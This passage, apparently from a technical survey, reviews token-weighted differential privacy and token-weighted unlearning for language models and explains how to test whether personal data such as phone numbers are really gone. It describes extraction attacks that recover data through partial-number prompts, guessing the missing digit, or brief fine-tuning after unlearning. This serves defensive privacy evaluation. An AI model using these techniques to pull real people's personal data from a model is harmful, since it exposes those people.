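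Zhao and colleagues instead redact what the detector finds and use DP-SGD on every sentence that a second, more cautious detector suspects. If the first detector misses a share γ of secrets, the guarantee averaged over secrets improves from ε to

log(1 + γ(e^ε − 1))

With ε = 1 and γ = 0.1, this is about 0.16. A secret that the first detector misses still has ε = 1, provided the second detector catches it. Loss masking would not give the same result as redaction, because a masked token still affects the gradients of later tokens.

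### ATDP: more weight on private tokens

Yu and colleagues' adaptive token-weighted differential privacy (ATDP) adds token weights to DP-SGD. Private tokens and very common function words keep weight 1, and all other tokens get a smaller weight w. The trainer sums each record's weighted token gradients, clips the total, and adds noise to the whole gradient as usual. ATDP runs for a few epochs after other training, with noise that grows from epoch to epoch and occasionally resets.

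If a share α of the tokens is private and r is the share of the gradient's energy (its squared length) that they should supply, the formula for the weight is

w = α(1 − r) / (r(1 − α))

With r = 0.5, this gives w = 0.11 for 10% private tokens and w = 0.25 for 20%. But energy depends on the square of the weight:

r(w) = ‖g_private‖² / (‖g_private‖² + w²‖g_other‖²)

If token gradients have similar lengths and unrelated directions, each group's energy is proportional to its number of tokens. The private tokens then supply 90% and 80% of the energy rather than half, and reaching half would take weights of 1/3 and 1/2. The linear formula is correct only if all the gradients within each group point the same way.

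Yu and colleagues' default detector tier also marks far more than 20% of tokens. *Just Fine-tune Twice* reports 45% on Wikipedia text, and at that rate the formula gives w = 0.82, which is hardly any weighting.

A more basic problem is that these weights do the opposite of down-weighting private tokens. The loss still rewards the model for predicting them, and clipping can make this worse. Suppose the private tokens' gradient has length 3, the other tokens' gradient has length 9 at right angles to it, and the clipping threshold C is 1. Without weights, clipping shrinks the private part to 0.32. With a weight of w = 0.11 on the other tokens, their part shrinks to about 1 before clipping, and the private part is 0.95 after clipping. The weights have tripled the private tokens' contribution to the clipped gradient, while the noise is the same.

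Any forgetting must therefore come from the noise. Yu and colleagues argue that the noise mainly corrupts the parameters that store private content, but DP-SGD adds equally strong noise to every parameter, whatever the token weights. Memorised strings may be easier to disrupt than general language skills, in which case the noise would erase them even without the weights. The experiments don't test this with a run that uses the same noise and equal weights. The only direct evidence of targeting is one sentence whose perplexity rose when its tokens were marked private and stayed stable when they were not.

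For the main test, Yu and colleagues planted one six-digit canary ten times. These are the results for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, with computing time relative to ordinary fine-tuning:

| Training | Perplexity | Exposure | Time | Reported ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.48 | 8.03 | 1 | – |
| Ordinary, then ATDP | 21.00 | 2.97 | 4.3 | – |
| Redacted text | 24.67 | 5.60 | 1 | – |
| Redacted text, then ATDP | 22.60 | 2.21 | 4.3 | below 2.58 |
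| Just Fine-tune Twice | 23.45 | 2.80 | 68 | 2.58 |
| Just Fine-tune Twice, then ATDP | 23.87 | 0.43 | 71 | 2.58 |
| DP-SGD | 27.05 | 1.36 | 67 | 2.58 |

ATDP after redacted training takes 94% less time than Just Fine-tune Twice, with similar exposure. The differences among the low exposures mean little, because a number that a model has not memorised has an exposure above x with probability 2⁻ˣ. Even an exposure of 2.97 or more would occur by chance about one time in eight. The fall from 8.03 is a real improvement. In a larger GPT-2 fine-tuned on customer-service dialogues, exposure fell from the maximum of 19.93 to 12.85, which still ranks the canary about 135th among a million candidates.

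The comparison also favours ATDP because, in the redacted runs, the ATDP stage receives correct labels even though the detector missed the canary during redaction. A real detector that missed a number during redaction would probably miss it again.

In the last column, Yu and colleagues combine the privacy losses of the noisy stages, and ATDP's few very noisy steps don't change the second decimal of the total. But the redacted stage trains on unmarked text without noise, so the combined procedure has no record-level guarantee. If a canary is left unmarked, the selective guarantee fails too.

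### SA-ADP: noise set by sensitivity

*SA-ADP* (Etuk and Matrawy, 2025) varies the noise instead of the weights. It scores each type of personal data by how rare it is among the detected items (40% of the score), whether it can be linked to other data (30%) and whether privacy law protects it (30%). A language model gives yes-or-no answers to the last two. Types that score above 0.5 get noise with σ = 3, lower-scoring types get σ = 2, and all other tokens get none.

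The formula makes fewer distinctions than it seems to. A type with two yes answers scores at least 0.6 and always gets the stronger noise. A type with one yes gets the stronger noise unless it makes up about half of all detected items, and a type with none can't score above 0.4.

Etuk and Matrawy fine-tuned GPT-2 on four datasets. Two of them show the pattern:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Perplexity | Reported ε |
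|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service dialogues (ABCD) | Ordinary | 97.69% | 1.03 | – |
| | SA-ADP | 97.68% | 1.03 | 0.186 |
| | DP-SGD, σ = 3 | 97.72% | 1.10 | 0.940 |
| Wikipedia text | Ordinary | 62.55% | 2.95 | – |
| | SA-ADP | 60.96% | 3.05 | 0.770 |
| | DP-SGD, σ = 3 | 25.01% | 133.51 | 1.126 |

SA-ADP performs almost as well as ordinary training, and its reported ε is lower than DP-SGD's. This lower ε would make SA-ADP more private than adding noise at σ = 3 to every update, which can't be right because SA-ADP never uses more noise than that and adds none to most tokens.

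SA-ADP's privacy accounting has at least four faults. Tokens that receive no noise have no finite ε under ordinary differential privacy. Selective privacy doesn't protect them either, because the gradient for "today" depends on the phone number before it, as Shi and colleagues recognised for recurrent networks. SA-ADP also clips each token separately, so a long record can change the sum by many times C. Etuk and Matrawy fix the Rényi order at 32 and δ at 10⁻⁵, which makes the second term of the conversion formula log(100,000)/31, or 0.37. No ε can be smaller than that, but they report values below 0.19 for two datasets. They also ran no extraction or membership attack, so the good task results are not evidence of privacy.

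### When a score breaks the guarantee

Token weights are compatible with DP-SGD under one condition. Write the gradient of record xᵢ as

gᵢ = Σₜ wₜ ∇ℓₜ, with wₜ = h(xᵢ, θ, public data)

Here ℓₜ is the loss on token t, and θ is the current model, which the privacy accounting already covers. If Ingrid Falk's record is removed, the sum loses one clipped gradient of length at most C, and every other record's gradient stays the same. The usual privacy analysis therefore holds for any weights, even negative ones.

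Now let the weights also depend on other private records. Removing her record may change the weights in m other records of the batch. Each of their clipped gradients can change by up to 2C, so the sum can change by

C + 2mC = (2m + 1)C

The noise was calibrated for a change of C in the gradient sum, but removing one patient's record can change the sum by more than that. The hospital blacklist, for example, excludes words found in only one patient's records. If "beekeeper" appears only in the records of Ingrid Falk and one other patient, it is a normal training target. Removing her record puts the word on the blacklist, which changes the other patient's gradient. If she shares 20 such words, each with a different patient, removing her record could change the sum by as much as 41C.

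*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) demonstrates the same failure for approximate deduplication before DP-SGD, where one example can affect several others in the filtered data. The condition sorts the scores described so far:

| Score or weight | Private information from other records | Separate accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Search pattern or publicly trained detector | None | No |
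| Surprise under a public model | None | No |
| Advantage over a public model | None beyond θ | No |
| Hospital blacklist | Word counts across patients | Yes |
| SA-ADP's rarity score | Counts across the dataset | Yes |
| ATDP's corrections after each epoch | Errors found in sampled records | Yes |
| TRAP | Reference model trained on private records | Yes |
| DuoLearn | The same, and the ranking of tokens within a batch | Yes |

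Surprise Masking's threshold also belongs in the second group if the trainer tunes it on private examples. The method copies masks between one person's records, which is safe only if the privacy guarantee treats all of that person's records as a single record.

A trainer can add noise to the counts, but *DP-SelFT* (2026), which selects parts of a model for private fine-tuning, notes that private selection statistics either use up more of the privacy budget or become very noisy. The noise would be too large for the blacklist, which has to distinguish a count of 1 from a count of 2. A patient with 400 distinct words changes 400 counts by one each, a combined change of length √400 = 20. With a noise multiplier of σ = 1, Gaussian noise would have a standard deviation of 20 on every count. Some other steps are easier to account for. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) bounds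 the extra privacy loss from deduplication, scaling and several other common operations without making them private.

Training the reference model with DP-SGD too solves this. If both models use the same records, their values of ε add up. If they use separate halves, as in TRAP, each record directly affects only one training run. A record in the reference half can affect the released model only through the private reference, so the overall ε is the larger of the two. TRAP trains its reference model without DP-SGD, so the records in that half have no formal protection, even if the trainer adds noise to every update of the released model.

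## Using token weights to unlearn after training

Sometimes the model has already learned the data. Ingrid Falk may ask a company to delete her number months after training, or a detector may have missed it. The company can then change the trained model using two collections of text: a forget set, which holds what the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should behave as before. The usual objective adds a loss for each:

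L(θ) = Σ_retain ℓᵣ(xₜ) + λ Σ_forget zₜ ℓ_f(xₜ)

The retain loss ℓᵣ is normally the ordinary loss or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The forget loss ℓ_f is often log p, which amounts to gradient ascent. The simplest methods set the token weight zₜ to 1 for every token.

In principle, the retain set is all the other training data. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) notes that storage, privacy or access constraints often rule this out, so trainers use a sample, and the objective doesn't protect abilities that the sample doesn't exercise.

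### Why forgetting every word does damage

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) gives the example "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", in which only the word "Carrie" contains the fact to forget. A forget loss applied to the whole sentence also trains the model not to write "King" after "Stephen", or "is" after "novel".

Zhou, Qiang and colleagues measured the damage unlearning does to a model in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and compare it with a model retrained on the rest. With negative preference optimisation (NPO), a form of gradient ascent that weakens as an answer becomes less probable than it was originally, forgetting 5% of the authors cut the model's utility score from 0.76 to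 0.11.

They then had ChatGPT mark the unwanted words and applied NPO only to those. Utility still fell by 74%. The loss on the unmarked words had risen even though the forget loss no longer covered them, so they trained the model on those words with the ordinary loss as well. They also replaced NPO with a term that lowers the unwanted token's own logit, because a model can reduce a token's probability by raising the logits of all the others. With both changes, the model kept about 70% of its utility even when forgetting 10% of the authors.

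Using an outside service to identify private words means sharing text that someone has asked to have deleted. The next four methods avoid this by computing the token weights from the model itself.

### One key token and a substitute

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models*, look for the token that lets the model complete the rest of a private value. If Hₖ is the loss −log p at token k, its memorisation factor is

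Dₖ = (Hₖ − Hₖ₊₁) / Hₖ

The score is high where the model assigns a low probability to one token and a high probability to the next. In the phone number (713) 853-6247, the method picks the 8, and in "101 California St. Suite 1950" it picks the start of "Suite". The trainer applies gradient ascent to that token alone, then trains the model to give a made-up value for the same person, a step Kuo and colleagues call memory implanting.

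LLaMA2-7B was fine-tuned on Enron emails, then tested with three kinds of prompts meant to extract the phone numbers of 468 people. The risk score is based on points for full and partial matches and is not a percentage.

| Tokens forgotten | Substitute implanted | Risk score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 69.8 | 16.2 |
| None | Yes | 21.7 | 14.6 |
| Whole number | No | 0.0 | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
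| Whole number | Yes | 0.2 | 16.3 |
| Key token | No | 0.0 | 297.8 |
| Key token | Yes | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| First token | Yes | 26.7 | 15.2 |
| Second token | Yes | 2.3 | 15.9 |
| Third token | Yes | 1.1 | 15.4 |

The substitute is the main reason the model stays usable. When the trainer implants one, forgetting the whole phone number works about as well as forgetting only the key token. The choice of token matters more for street addresses. With a substitute, forgetting the whole address gave a perplexity of 33.6, against 19.5 for forgetting only the key token, at similar risk. Forgetting only the first token gives poor protection, perhaps because that token is often an opening bracket that the model can leave out.

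Addresses were also harder to protect. Their risk score fell from 60.8 to 7.3, and GPT-4o's rating of the model's emails dropped from 5.0 to 3.6 out of 10. On a second collection, of fraud emails, the risk score fell from 13.7 to 0.3 for 50 phone numbers and from 11.7 to 3.0 for 50 addresses.

I think an average exposure of 0.05 for ten protected numbers is a warning sign, although an appendix to *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models* presents it as the best result among the defences. A number that a model has never learned has an expected exposure of 1/ln 2, or about 1.4, and ten numbers that the attacks could not extract in the first place averaged 1.57. An exposure of 0.05 puts the true number among the least probable 4% of candidates, which suggests over-suppression that can reveal a secret.

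### Weights from uncertainty

Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight each token by the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens:

Eᵢ = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v) and zᵢ = nEᵢ / Σⱼ Eⱼ

Here v runs over the vocabulary and n is the number of tokens in the answer, so the weights average 1. The trainer recomputes them as the model changes. The reasoning is that a word such as "the" has few alternatives, while a name or a profession has many.

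On TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B and 10% of the authors to forget, entropy weighting did better than plain gradient ascent. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between them. Entropy weighting reached about 0.32 and lost 3.5% of utility, while gradient ascent reached 0.002 and lost 4.3%. Entropy weighting also lowered the average probability of the informative words from 0.957 to 0.415, the same as in the retrained model, while gradient ascent lowered it to 0.578. With the older Llama 2 7B, however, entropy weighting failed the test (p = 0.01), while NPO passed but lost more utility.

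Koh and colleagues also used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The accuracy of StableLM Zephyr 3B fell from 53.0% to 36.5% on biology and from 35.8% to 29.8% on cybersecurity. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell from 45.0% to 35.2%. Selecting named entities lowered accuracy as much on biology and slightly more on cybersecurity, with almost the same MMLU score.

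### Weights from hidden context

TokenUnlearn, described by Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, tests how much each answer token depends on the subject of the question. The trainer hides the nouns in the question and measures the change

Δᵢ = |log p(xᵢ | full context) − log p(xᵢ | nouns hidden)|

and combines it with entropy, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1:

φᵢ = 0.7Δᵢ + 0.3Eᵢ

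Hard selection gives weight 1 to the top 20% of tokens in each example and 0 to the rest. Soft weighting uses

zᵢ = exp(φᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ/τ)

with τ = 0.5. Since φ lies between 0 and 1, no token can get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another, so soft weighting still spends much of its effort on harmless words. That may be why hard selection preserved more of the retained answers in all twelve of the paper's TOFU comparisons.

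Before unlearning, Qwen-3-8B's extraction scores were around 0.9 for both the authors to be forgotten and the other authors. Gradient ascent alone lowered them to 0.174 and 0.454, respectively. With hard selection added, the scores were 0.121 for the authors to be forgotten and 0.662 for the others. On WMDP, adding hard selection to NPO raised the same model's MMLU accuracy from 57.1% to 61.6% and lowered its accuracy on the hazardous questions by about two more percentage points. Wu and Zhou did not test whether an attacker could recover the forgotten answers, and they warn against treating an unlearned model as equivalent to one that never had the data.

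### Weights learned from conflict with the retain set

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define the tokens to forget by what happens to everything else. If the model can lose a token while still doing as well as possible on the retain set, the token is specific to the forget set. If losing it makes the retain loss worse, it belongs to the general language. Testing each token separately would take a full optimisation per token, so their method, ATWU, learns a scorer alongside the model:

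zₜ = σ(w · hₜ)

Here hₜ is the model's internal representation of the token, w is a vector of learned numbers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The trainer alternates between updating the model with the scorer fixed and updating the scorer with the model fixed. One extra term keeps the average weight near a chosen budget ρ, since otherwise the scorer could select everything or nothing. A second term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

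The forget loss, p^β log p, is lowest at p = e^(−1/β), or about 0.7% when β = 0.2. The method therefore moves p toward a target probability, as UNDIAL does. The full version also puts the token's score in the exponent.

Yüce and colleagues used a language model to judge answers to paraphrased questions. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU when the task is to forget 10% of the authors. "Forgotten" is the percentage reduction in the judge's score on those authors, "lost" is the reduction on the others, and "net" is the difference.

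| Token weights | Forget loss | Forgotten | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Gradient ascent | 48.7 | 9.3 | 39.4 |
| Correct labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| All equal | Gradient ascent that fades with p | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| ATWU | p^β log p | 61.9 | 3.4 | 58.5 |
| ATWU | p^β log p, score in exponent | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |
| Correct labels | p^β log p | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |

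Plain gradient ascent with perfect token labels does no better than a fading loss with no token weights. Much of the difference between published methods may therefore come from their losses rather than from how well they pick tokens. With a suitable loss, though, correct labels more than double the net score.

With Llama 3.1 8B, ATWU's net score was 91.7, compared with 85.9 for the next best method. Each result comes from a single run, and the comparison doesn't include TokenUnlearn. ATWU also gained less on the smallest forget sets, which give the scorer little to learn from. This is a problem for deletion requests, because one person's may concern only a handful of sentences.

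### Which digits each method selects

Suppose the model has memorised "Call Ingrid Falk on 555-0142 today." and the company wants it to forget the number. The table uses invented probabilities and entropies for the tokens after her name. The formulas give the values in the last three columns.

| Token | p | p, name hidden | Entropy | Memorisation factor | Entropy weight | TokenUnlearn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
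| on | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.30 | – | 1.73 | 0.18 |
| 555 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| - | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | −4.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 014 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| today | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2.40 | – | 3.19 | 0.31 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | – | 0.93 | 0.09 |

Proactive Privacy Amnesia picks "014", narrowly ahead of "555", which scores well because a predictable hyphen follows it. Entropy weighting at first wrongly gives "today" eight times the weight of "014", because the model's predictions have low entropy for a number it has memorised and higher entropy for ordinary words. The digits would gain weight once the model's predictions of them became less certain. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that deeply memorised facts can have low entropy and rely on the hidden-context signal to catch them. In this example the signal does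 catch the number, and TokenUnlearn selects "014" and "today".

ATWU's choice depends on the retain set. No other email needs "014" or "2" after this name, so an ideal scorer would select both. If the retain set contains other company phone numbers, it should spare "555" and the hyphen. (The harm index of Jeon and colleagues makes no choice among tokens.)

The probability of the whole number is a product:

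p(555) · p(- | 555) · p(014 | 555-) · p(2 | 555-014)

The product of the token probabilities starts at about 0.85. If the trainer pushes the third factor down to one in a million, the product falls below one in a million and an attack that asks for the number will fail. But an attacker who includes "555-014" in the prompt skips the first three factors, and the fourth may still be 0.999. An attacker who doesn't know "014" can try all 1,000 possibilities for that token and look for the one after which the model is unusually sure of the next digit. Suppressing "555" instead would leave more of the number exposed, since the model could still complete "Ingrid Falk's number is 555-" with "0142".

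Updates to one token also affect its neighbours, so how much of the number survives unlearning has to be tested. Kuo and colleagues gave the attacker everything up to and including the key digit, as in "The phone number of John Griffith is (713) 8". Their method's exact-match score rose from 0.0 to 9.8. A model trained with gradient ascent on the whole number scored 1.8 but could no longer write usable emails. LLaMA2-7B splits phone numbers into single digits, so an attacker who lacks the key digit needs only ten prompts to try every value.

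A trainer could forget the later tokens as well. For addresses, Kuo and colleagues found that this lowered the risk score only from 4.7 to 4.4 and reduced the email rating from 3.6 to 2.9. For phone numbers, applying a bounded loss, such as ATWU's, to every digit might work better, but none of these experiments tried it.

### What carries over from invented authors to real people

Of the four methods, only Proactive Privacy Amnesia has results on real private details. TOFU uses invented authors, and WMDP tests subject knowledge that doesn't involve individuals. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that findings on such benchmarks may not hold for private data. A fact in these benchmarks can be worded in many ways and is tied to other facts, whereas a postcode has one correct form and can't be inferred from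 unrelated details about other people. They found, for example, that storing a model at lower precision, which restores some forgotten knowledge on other benchmarks, barely restores private data, though other ways of recovering the data worked well.

The damage from forgetting whole sentences should carry over, since it affects ordinary words that occur in any text, and the Enron results show the same collapse. The importance of the loss probably does too. The case for entropy is weaker. In TOFU, a retrained model still gives the informative words an average probability of 0.415, because many of them are guessable. The right value for "014" is about 0.001, so matching the retrained model on TOFU doesn't show that a method can lower a random string's probability to chance without going below it.

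The only test of ATWU on real people is RWKU, which covers public figures that a model learned about in pretraining. With ten people to forget and Phi-3-Mini as the model, ATWU removed 81.4% of the judged knowledge but lost 22.7% on the retain set, compared with 3.5% on TOFU with the larger Llama. Facts about celebrities are spread over many documents and connected to many other facts. A private phone number should be easier to separate from other knowledge, so the loss may be smaller for ordinary people.

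### Resetting part of the model

*Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (Boutet and Magnana, 2025) presents a different method, SANI, which has no forget loss. The trainer randomly resets half the neurons in the model's last layer, then fine-tunes the model on the original data with every blacklisted term excluded as a target. The blacklist and the main data, hospital discharge summaries, are those described earlier.

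The team first trained BERT on the summaries for 64 epochs, long enough for it to memorise many identifiers. One epoch of repair raised the privacy score (1 means the model never produces an identifier) by about 0.3. After 13 epochs, a fifth of the original training length, privacy was close to that of a model trained with the blacklist from the start, and accuracy had returned to its earlier level of about 0.72. GPT-2 showed the same pattern with lower accuracy. Repair without the reset raised privacy by only 0.2 in the first epoch and never matched repair with it, which suggests that masking alone removes some of what a model has already learned, but slowly.

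Nothing in SANI pushes the true value below its alternatives, so it should be less likely to leave the suspiciously low probabilities that gradient ascent can produce. However, it needs the original training data and a list of everything to forget, and it resets only the last layer, so the layers below may keep what they stored. It also works best on frequent terms, while a private phone number is more likely to be rare. When Boutet and Magnana applied it to 380 names and other terms from the books used to pretrain BERT, the number of times the model produced one of them fell from 470,000 to 60,000 after one epoch, but very rare terms appeared slightly more often.

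### When to retrain instead

If the data entered during fine-tuning, the company can often repeat the run from the original model with the private tokens masked. This costs far less than pretraining, keeps the harmless words in the affected documents, and leaves no trace of the number from the earlier run. Retraining is usually the better choice, especially before the company publishes the model's parameters, since it cannot recall them afterwards. *PrivUn* (2026) supports this with tests on Enron emails and news. After a little further fine-tuning, an attacker recovered 13% of the supposedly forgotten personal data from a retrained model, and between 53% and 66% from models each treated with one of seven unlearning methods.

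*LACUNA* (2026) calls filtering the data and retraining the most straightforward way to remove what a model learned in pretraining, but says this is infeasible at current training costs. Token-weighted unlearning is therefore a reasonable stopgap if the company keeps the model on its own servers, where it can also filter the output.

Retraining without someone's data removes only the copies that were found, and it can expose other people's data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes an experiment that used 25,000 prompts to extract email addresses from a model, removed those addresses from the data and fine-tuned again. The same prompts then extracted addresses they hadn't extracted before, and it took four rounds before they produced no new ones. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes how this could affect someone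 who doesn't request deletion because he checked the model and found that it didn't reveal his data. After the company processes everyone else's requests and publishes the final model, that model may reveal his data, and he can no longer request deletion.

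## Testing whether the personal data are gone

A company that masked Ingrid Falk's number during training, or tried to remove it afterwards, still has to find out what the model can reveal. Planning has to start before training, because some comparisons need data that no version of the model has trained on. The tester should do the following, in order:

1. Set aside private values of the same types and from the same source, and keep them out of training. Splitting people at random, with all of one person's records on the same side, keeps the two groups comparable.
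2. Keep other models for comparison: the model as it was before training on the records, a model trained on them without a defence and, if affordable, one trained on everything except the private data.
3. Attack every model with the same prompts, using both greedy and sampled extraction.
4. Compute several membership inference scores.
5. Report the results for each type of data and for the people with the worst results.
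6. Measure utility.
7. Try to bring the data back by training the model further and by storing it at lower precision.

Running the attack on the undefended model shows whether the attack works at all. If it recovers nothing there, its failure against the defended model is not evidence that the defence works. Testing the attack on values kept out of training shows how many apparent extractions are lucky guesses.

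### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the attack can extract a share q of all private values. The chance that it extracts none of n independent values is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. If the attack extracts none of 300 values, it could therefore still extract up to about 1% of all private values, at 95% confidence. In a training set with 50,000 people's phone numbers, that could be about 500 numbers.

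The limit is higher if the values aren't independent. A name, a phone number and two addresses in one email signature may well leak together, so 300 values from 75 signatures could provide little more evidence than 75 independent values. The limit would then be about 4%.

Subtracting lucky guesses adds uncertainty. If the attack produces 12 of 300 trained values and 5 of 300 held-out ones, the difference is 2.3 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 5.0.

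The test can also miss a secret if it draws too few samples per value. A secret that appears in 0.5% of a model's outputs has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 128 samples, the number that Tyagi and colleagues drew in their main experiment. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 600 samples. A trainer can instead calculate the chance of a verbatim extraction without sampling, by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token of the true value. This takes one pass through the model per value, so the trainer can check every value that the detector marked instead of 300 of them. To find values that the detector missed, someone still has to read a random sample of the training text.

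Membership scores are just as noisy. With 300 members and 300 non-members, an uninformative score has an AUC between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of tests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold depends on only three non-members. Reporting the worst of several scores, as in the TRAP experiments, protects against relying on a weak attack but makes false alarms more likely. If four independent scores each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 19%. The tester can correct for this by shuffling the "member" and "non-member" labels many times and recording how high the worst score gets by chance.

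A single membership score can also fail completely. *PrivUn*, a benchmark for the unlearning of personal data, tests Min-K, which judges membership from the least probable tokens in a text. Its AUC was 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 afterwards, although other attacks recovered plenty of personal data from the same model. The researchers conclude that Min-K measures the wrong thing, because it judges whole texts rather than particular details. An AUC below 0.5 could also mean that the non-member texts were easier to predict, which randomly splitting the texts into members and non-members would have prevented.

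### Prompts that give the wrong answer

Most extraction tests take their prompts from the beginning of a training text. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) show that this choice strongly affects how much text a model reproduces. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on 83 billion tokens, including book passages that each filled the context window (the 8,192 tokens that the model can process at once). Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the largest model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens without error for 248 of the 500 passages that appeared 128 times in the training data. When the prompt started slightly later in the passage, recall dropped sharply, and longer prompts made up for only part of the loss.

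In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues placed 4,000 tokens of unrelated text before each repeated passage. They then prompted the model with 500 tokens of the passage and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the true one. For the largest model, overlap was 0.181 even after 128 repetitions, which is close to the overlap between two unrelated texts (about 0.18). Xu and colleagues recommend moving sensitive text deeper into the context as a defence.

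Their perplexity figures are less reassuring, because the same model's perplexity on the true continuation was 82 for passages that appeared once but only 3.6 for those that appeared 128 times. If the four tokens of a phone number were as predictable as the average token in the repeated passages, the model would produce the number about once in 175 attempts. The real rate would probably be lower, since private digits are usually harder to predict than the average word, but the model has clearly learned a lot about text that the overlap test counts as safe.

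A tester should vary both the length and the position of the prompt. One version should start where the training sequence started, and another should have enough text in front of the prompt to give it the position it had in training. The tester should also compute the probability the model assigns to the true value each time, because a repetitive or incoherent continuation can hide partial memorisation. Xu and colleagues found that models often produce such text when they fail to retrieve a passage.

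The opposite mistake is to count copying from the prompt as recall. If an email in the prompt quotes an earlier message with Ingrid Falk's number, a model can repeat the number without having memorised it. The tester should search each prompt for the answer and also try the prompt with a different number in its place, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did with their canaries.

### Results that an average hides

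In 2024, researchers commonly stopped unlearning when average memorisation had fallen to the level of unseen text. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, showed that some passages can remain well above that level. They applied gradient ascent to 32 passages of 200 tokens that models in the GPT-Neo family had memorised, and measured the share of tokens that the model still predicted correctly. The average met the unseen-text target of 33%, but the model still correctly predicted more than 60% of the tokens in five passages and fewer than 10% in eight others.

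An attacker may be able to extract passages with unusually high scores directly, and can identify others by their unusually low scores. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou therefore count the passages that score outside the range they treat as normal, 15% to 60%. For personal data, the tester can compare the score of each person's most exposed value with the same model's scores on held-out values of that type. The tester needs separate results for each type because they can differ widely, as they did for usernames and account IDs in the Code PII experiment.

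Utility tests can miss failures too. In one unlearning experiment in *PrivUn*, a model was trained with DPO to give harmless answers instead of private details. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 52.59 to 52.31. But its score on questions that required a written answer about news articles fell from 27.35 to 0.

### Asking again after further training

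A model can pass every output test and still hold the data in a form that a little training brings back. *PrivUn* measures this for 19 variants of unlearning after training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B for five epochs on news articles and personal details from the Enron emails. They then used each variant to unlearn some of the details and attacked the model in three ways: asking directly for a named person's details, putting examples of such questions and answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on 50 examples before asking.

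These are the shares of personal details recovered when unlearning targeted a fifth of them. The rows for unlearning methods cover the targeted details, and the last column is the score on the news questions:

| Model | Direct question | Examples in prompt | After fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 14.53% | 29.94% | 60.60% | 27.35 |
| Retrained without the details | 0.02% | 4.95% | 13.14% | 26.69 |
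| Gradient ascent | 0.49% | 0.49% | 54.27% | 26.71 |
| NPO | 0.49% | 0.24% | 56.83% | 23.78 |
| DPO | 0.00% | 30.61% | 65.98% | 9.97 |
| RMU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 18.32% | 8.35 |
| Random mapping, with training on retained text | 40.73% | 36.10% | 65.12% | 32.31 |

DPO appears to remove all the personal data when the model is asked directly, but adding a few examples to the prompt recovers as much as it does from the original model. Random mapping, which pairs each question with another question's answer, nearly tripled the share of private details that the model gave when asked directly, perhaps because it still trains the model on questions about such details and on real answers to them.

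The retrained model shows how much an attacker can guess. After fine-tuning, it produced 13.14% of details that it had never trained on, probably because 50 examples are enough to teach the usual form of a company email address. If guessing accounts for the same 13.14% in the model treated with NPO, the attack recovered about 92% of what the original model had learned beyond guessing:

(56.83 − 13.14) / (60.60 − 13.14) ≈ 0.92

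This comparison is fair because the attack ran for three epochs on all three models. It ran for ten epochs on the models treated with gradient ascent, DPO and RMU, which may partly explain why it recovered more details from them than from the retrained model. Even with three epochs, the attack recovered more details from some unlearned models than from the original model, so a difference of a few points between methods means little.

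Gradient ascent and NPO also did suspiciously well when the prompt contained examples. Models unlearned with these methods produced less than 0.5% of the personal details, while the retrained model guessed about 5%. A model that had never learned the details would guess more of them correctly, so the low rate suggests that unlearning taught the models to avoid the answers.

Unlike the other methods, RMU pushes the model's internal representations of the unwanted text towards a random direction. It resisted fine-tuning best, but it also cut the news score by more than two-thirds, so part of its resistance may come from general damage to the model.

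The pattern also appeared with the birth dates and birthplaces of invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. Gradient ascent reduced direct answers about the targeted authors from 42.45% to zero, and fine-tuning brought back 26.19%. The rate for a retrained model was 2.13%.

### How one person's deletion affects another's data

*PrivUn* also tests details that the unlearning did not target. One test unlearned a fifth of the details with a version of gradient ascent that also trains on retained text. Direct questions then recovered less than 0.5% of either the targeted details or the others, so the unlearning had evidently suppressed both. Fine-tuning recovered 53.10% of the targeted details and 53.30% of the others.

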